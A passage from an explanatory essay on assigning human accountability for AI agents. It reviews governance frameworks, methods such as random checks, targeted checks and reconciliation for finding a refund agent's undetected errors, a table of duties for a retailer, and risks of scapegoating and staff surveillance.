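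Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA published in January 2026, is the guidance most specific to agents. It recommends dividing responsibility among the leaders who set an agent's goals and limits, the product team that builds and tests it, the cybersecurity team and the people who use it. Contracts should settle what outside suppliers are responsible for. The framework also recommends human approval at selected points, such as before an irreversible action, and regular audits of whether that approval is effective.

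The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication for managing AI risk. It also recommends that executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI, and that organisations assign people to override or switch off a system that does not perform as intended.

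ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and to make them known within the organisation. An annex lists further controls, including defined roles for AI, a way for people to report concerns, and a division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. An organisation may leave out any of these controls if it can justify doing so.

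A retailer could satisfy much of this with a policy that made "the AI governance committee" responsible for everything, and still have no individual accountable for the refund on day 34. NIST comes closest to a default rule because it makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, but it does not require organisations to name a person responsible for each agent.

Experts disagree about whether holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% of a panel said it does and 25% said it doesn't. Those who disagreed worried that treating AI as exceptional would distract from holding people and organisations to account, and would adapt existing methods instead. Both sides have a point, because owners, testers and auditors are established roles, but agents need many limits written out that a clerk already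 understands. Either side could accept the recommendation to assign clear decision rights before agents go live, which comes from the Accenture and Wharton report that Lichtenberg describes.

### Finding what the log misses

None of these arrangements helps with undiscovered failures, so organisations also need to make someone responsible for looking for them. Startups Magazine reports that only 18% of organisations in Asana's survey measure their agents' errors.

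Random checks are the simplest method and don't require a theory of what might be wrong. Suppose five of the 10,000 weekly decisions are bad, and the reviewer checks 200 at random, which takes her ten hours. Each bad decision has a 2% chance of being in her sample, so she will find at least one in about 10% of weeks (1 − 0.98⁵).

The expected wait is 1 divided by that chance, or about ten weeks, by which time the agent will have paid about 50 late requests. She has a 36% chance of finding nothing in those ten weeks, and would need about 30 weeks to be 95% sure of finding a late refund. These figures assume that she recognises every bad decision she reads. If she recognises only 80% of them, the expected wait is about 13 weeks.

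Targeted checks can find bad decisions much faster. Suppose software outside the agent marks 1,000 decisions a week as unusual because the conversation was long, the sum was large or the customer had asked before. The table compares three ways to use 200 checks, both when four of the five bad decisions are among those marked and when none are.

| How she spends 200 checks | Four of the five are among the unusual | None are among the unusual |
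|---|---|---|
| All at random | 10% a week; about 10 weeks | 10% a week; about 10 weeks |
| All on unusual decisions | 59% a week; under 2 weeks | Never finds one |
| 150 on unusual decisions, 50 at random from the rest | 48% a week; about 2 weeks | 3% a week; about 36 weeks |

Mixing the two is only slightly slower when the guess about what counts as unusual is right, and it still has some chance of finding the fault when the guess is wrong. The retailer should also change its definition of "unusual" from time to time, because a fault outside that definition could otherwise last for most of a year.

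Reconciliation means comparing the agent's records with an independent record of money or goods. The retailer could check the agent's log against the payment provider's records. It could also compare refunds with the parcels that reached its warehouse, to find refunds for goods that never came back.

Neither comparison would catch the late refunds if the customers returned their goods, because every payment and parcel would match. Comparing totals would be even less useful. If the retailer refunds £300,000 a week, £200 of late refunds is less than 0.1% of the total. The comparison has to check each refund individually and include the delivery date.

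At the drinks maker whose system kept ordering more cans, a cruder comparison might have been enough. An employee who compared daily production with customer orders would probably have noticed a surplus long before it reached hundreds of thousands of cans.

Complaints take little effort to collect but reveal only errors that somebody objects to. If the agent wrongly refused five customers a week and one in ten of them complained, the retailer would receive at least one complaint in about 41% of weeks, a much better detection rate than 200 random checks would give. The retailer depends on its staff to notice mistakes in the customer's favour, such as the late refunds. A warehouse worker, for example, might wonder why parcels are being returned six weeks after delivery.

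To be useful, a complaint must also reach someone who can act on it. The sub-postmasters and the people with false Robodebt debts complained for years. The retailer could send every complaint about a refund decision to the owner and have someone outside her department read a sample of her replies.

### Who does what for the refund agent

The five schemes are compatible because they deal with different parts of the problem. The table combines them for the retailer and adds people to the limits, dates and stop conditions already in the agent's authorisation record.

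| Duty | Who has it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the limits | The head of customer service; a named engineer builds them into the payment system | Authority over the refund policy |
| Tests the agent | The head of testing | The written limits, and time to try cases on both sides of each |
| Approves the launch | The executive | The limits, and a test report that lists what nobody tested |
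| Reviews decisions | The reviewer, for up to 800 a week | Three minutes for each, the delivery date, and the power to refuse |
| Looks for silent failures | An analyst in the finance department | The order, payment and warehouse records |
| Can stop the agent | The duty manager, at any hour | A switch that works without an engineer, and no penalty for a false alarm |
| Answers if nobody can explain a decision | The head of customer service, as owner | A budget to compensate customers, and the power to change or withdraw the agent |

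The analyst works in finance because the head of customer service would otherwise be checking her own limits and judging her own agent, and she might be slow to look for errors that would embarrass her. The duty manager has the switch because an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a week makes about 60 every hour, including when the owner is asleep or on holiday.

The table would have changed the events around day 34. The executive could not have approved the launch while the row for limits was empty. The head of testing would have had the 30-day rule when he chose his test cases. If a late refund had still gone out, the analyst would have found it in her next comparison and called the duty manager.

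At £15 an hour, a full-time reviewer costs £31,200 a year, three times as much as the late refunds. She is useful for handling requests that fit no rule and catching mistakes that nobody has thought of yet. The late refunds alone would not justify her wages, especially since a date check in the payment system would solve that problem. A smaller retailer might sensibly keep the other rows and pay for only ten hours of random checks a week, at £7,800 a year.

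### Scapegoats, paperwork and surveillance

Critics of named ownership fear that it gives the company a scapegoat. In a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers in the US, reported in Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026), three in four thought that IT leaders would take the blame if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Nearly a quarter thought that they would lose their own jobs after a serious public incident.

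In a survey commissioned by Workato, a software company, six in ten respondents agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents their organisation was using. Workato sells tools for controlling agents, so it had an interest in that result. IBM, which also sells such tools, found something similar. According to *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026), two-thirds of technology chiefs said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control.

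These surveys are a stronger argument against naming owners who have no power than against naming owners at all. If the table names nobody, the blame may still fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The retailer can test whether its owner has real power by asking if she could switch off the agent today without permission. She should also be able to refuse the role in writing if she lacks the staff or budget. If the executive then launches the agent anyway, there will be a record that the executive took the risk. Britain's regime for senior bankers similarly protects managers by penalising them only if they failed to take reasonable steps.

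People may also fill in the table and stop asking whether it is true. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate every year, although the controls behind it were inadequate. IBM's figures suggest the same danger. Nearly every executive reported that responsibility was assigned at board level, but only 40% of the organisations planned to change their AI policy after an incident had reached the top. Most of the others probably had something to change.

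The best protection is to rehearse the response to a failure. *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that only one in five organisations had tested a plan for responding to AI failures. The retailer could place an invented late refund in its records without telling the analyst, and time how long she takes to find it. It could also ring the duty manager at 3 a.m. and ask her to stop a copy of the agent. If she has lost the password, the retailer will learn before a real failure that the row with her name on it is wrong.

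Records kept to hold people responsible can also be used to monitor them. The retailer might record how many seconds its reviewer spends on each refund, to show that she had time to think. Such a figure can reveal that a review was only a formality, and the allegation against Cigna's doctors relies on one. But a manager could use the same data to rank reviewers by speed, which would push them to read less. Staff who think every click counts against them are also less likely to report mistakes, which would make a blameless review much less useful.

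The retailer can reduce this risk by keeping detailed records of what the agent does and recording only what it needs about staff. It needs to know who approved, changed or stopped an action and what that person saw at the time, but not their keystrokes or private messages. The owner can receive a weekly figure for the average time the whole team spends on each refund, which is enough to show that the work doesn't fit into the team's hours. European and British data protection law supports this approach because it requires employers to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data and to collect no more than they need for it.

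Some conflict will remain, because an investigator who suspects that a reviewer approved refunds without reading the requests will want that reviewer's individual times, which an average would hide. The retailer could have someone outside the reviewer's department keep those times for a few months and release them only for a named investigation. It should tell reviewers about this, and about the invented requests in their queue, before they start the job.
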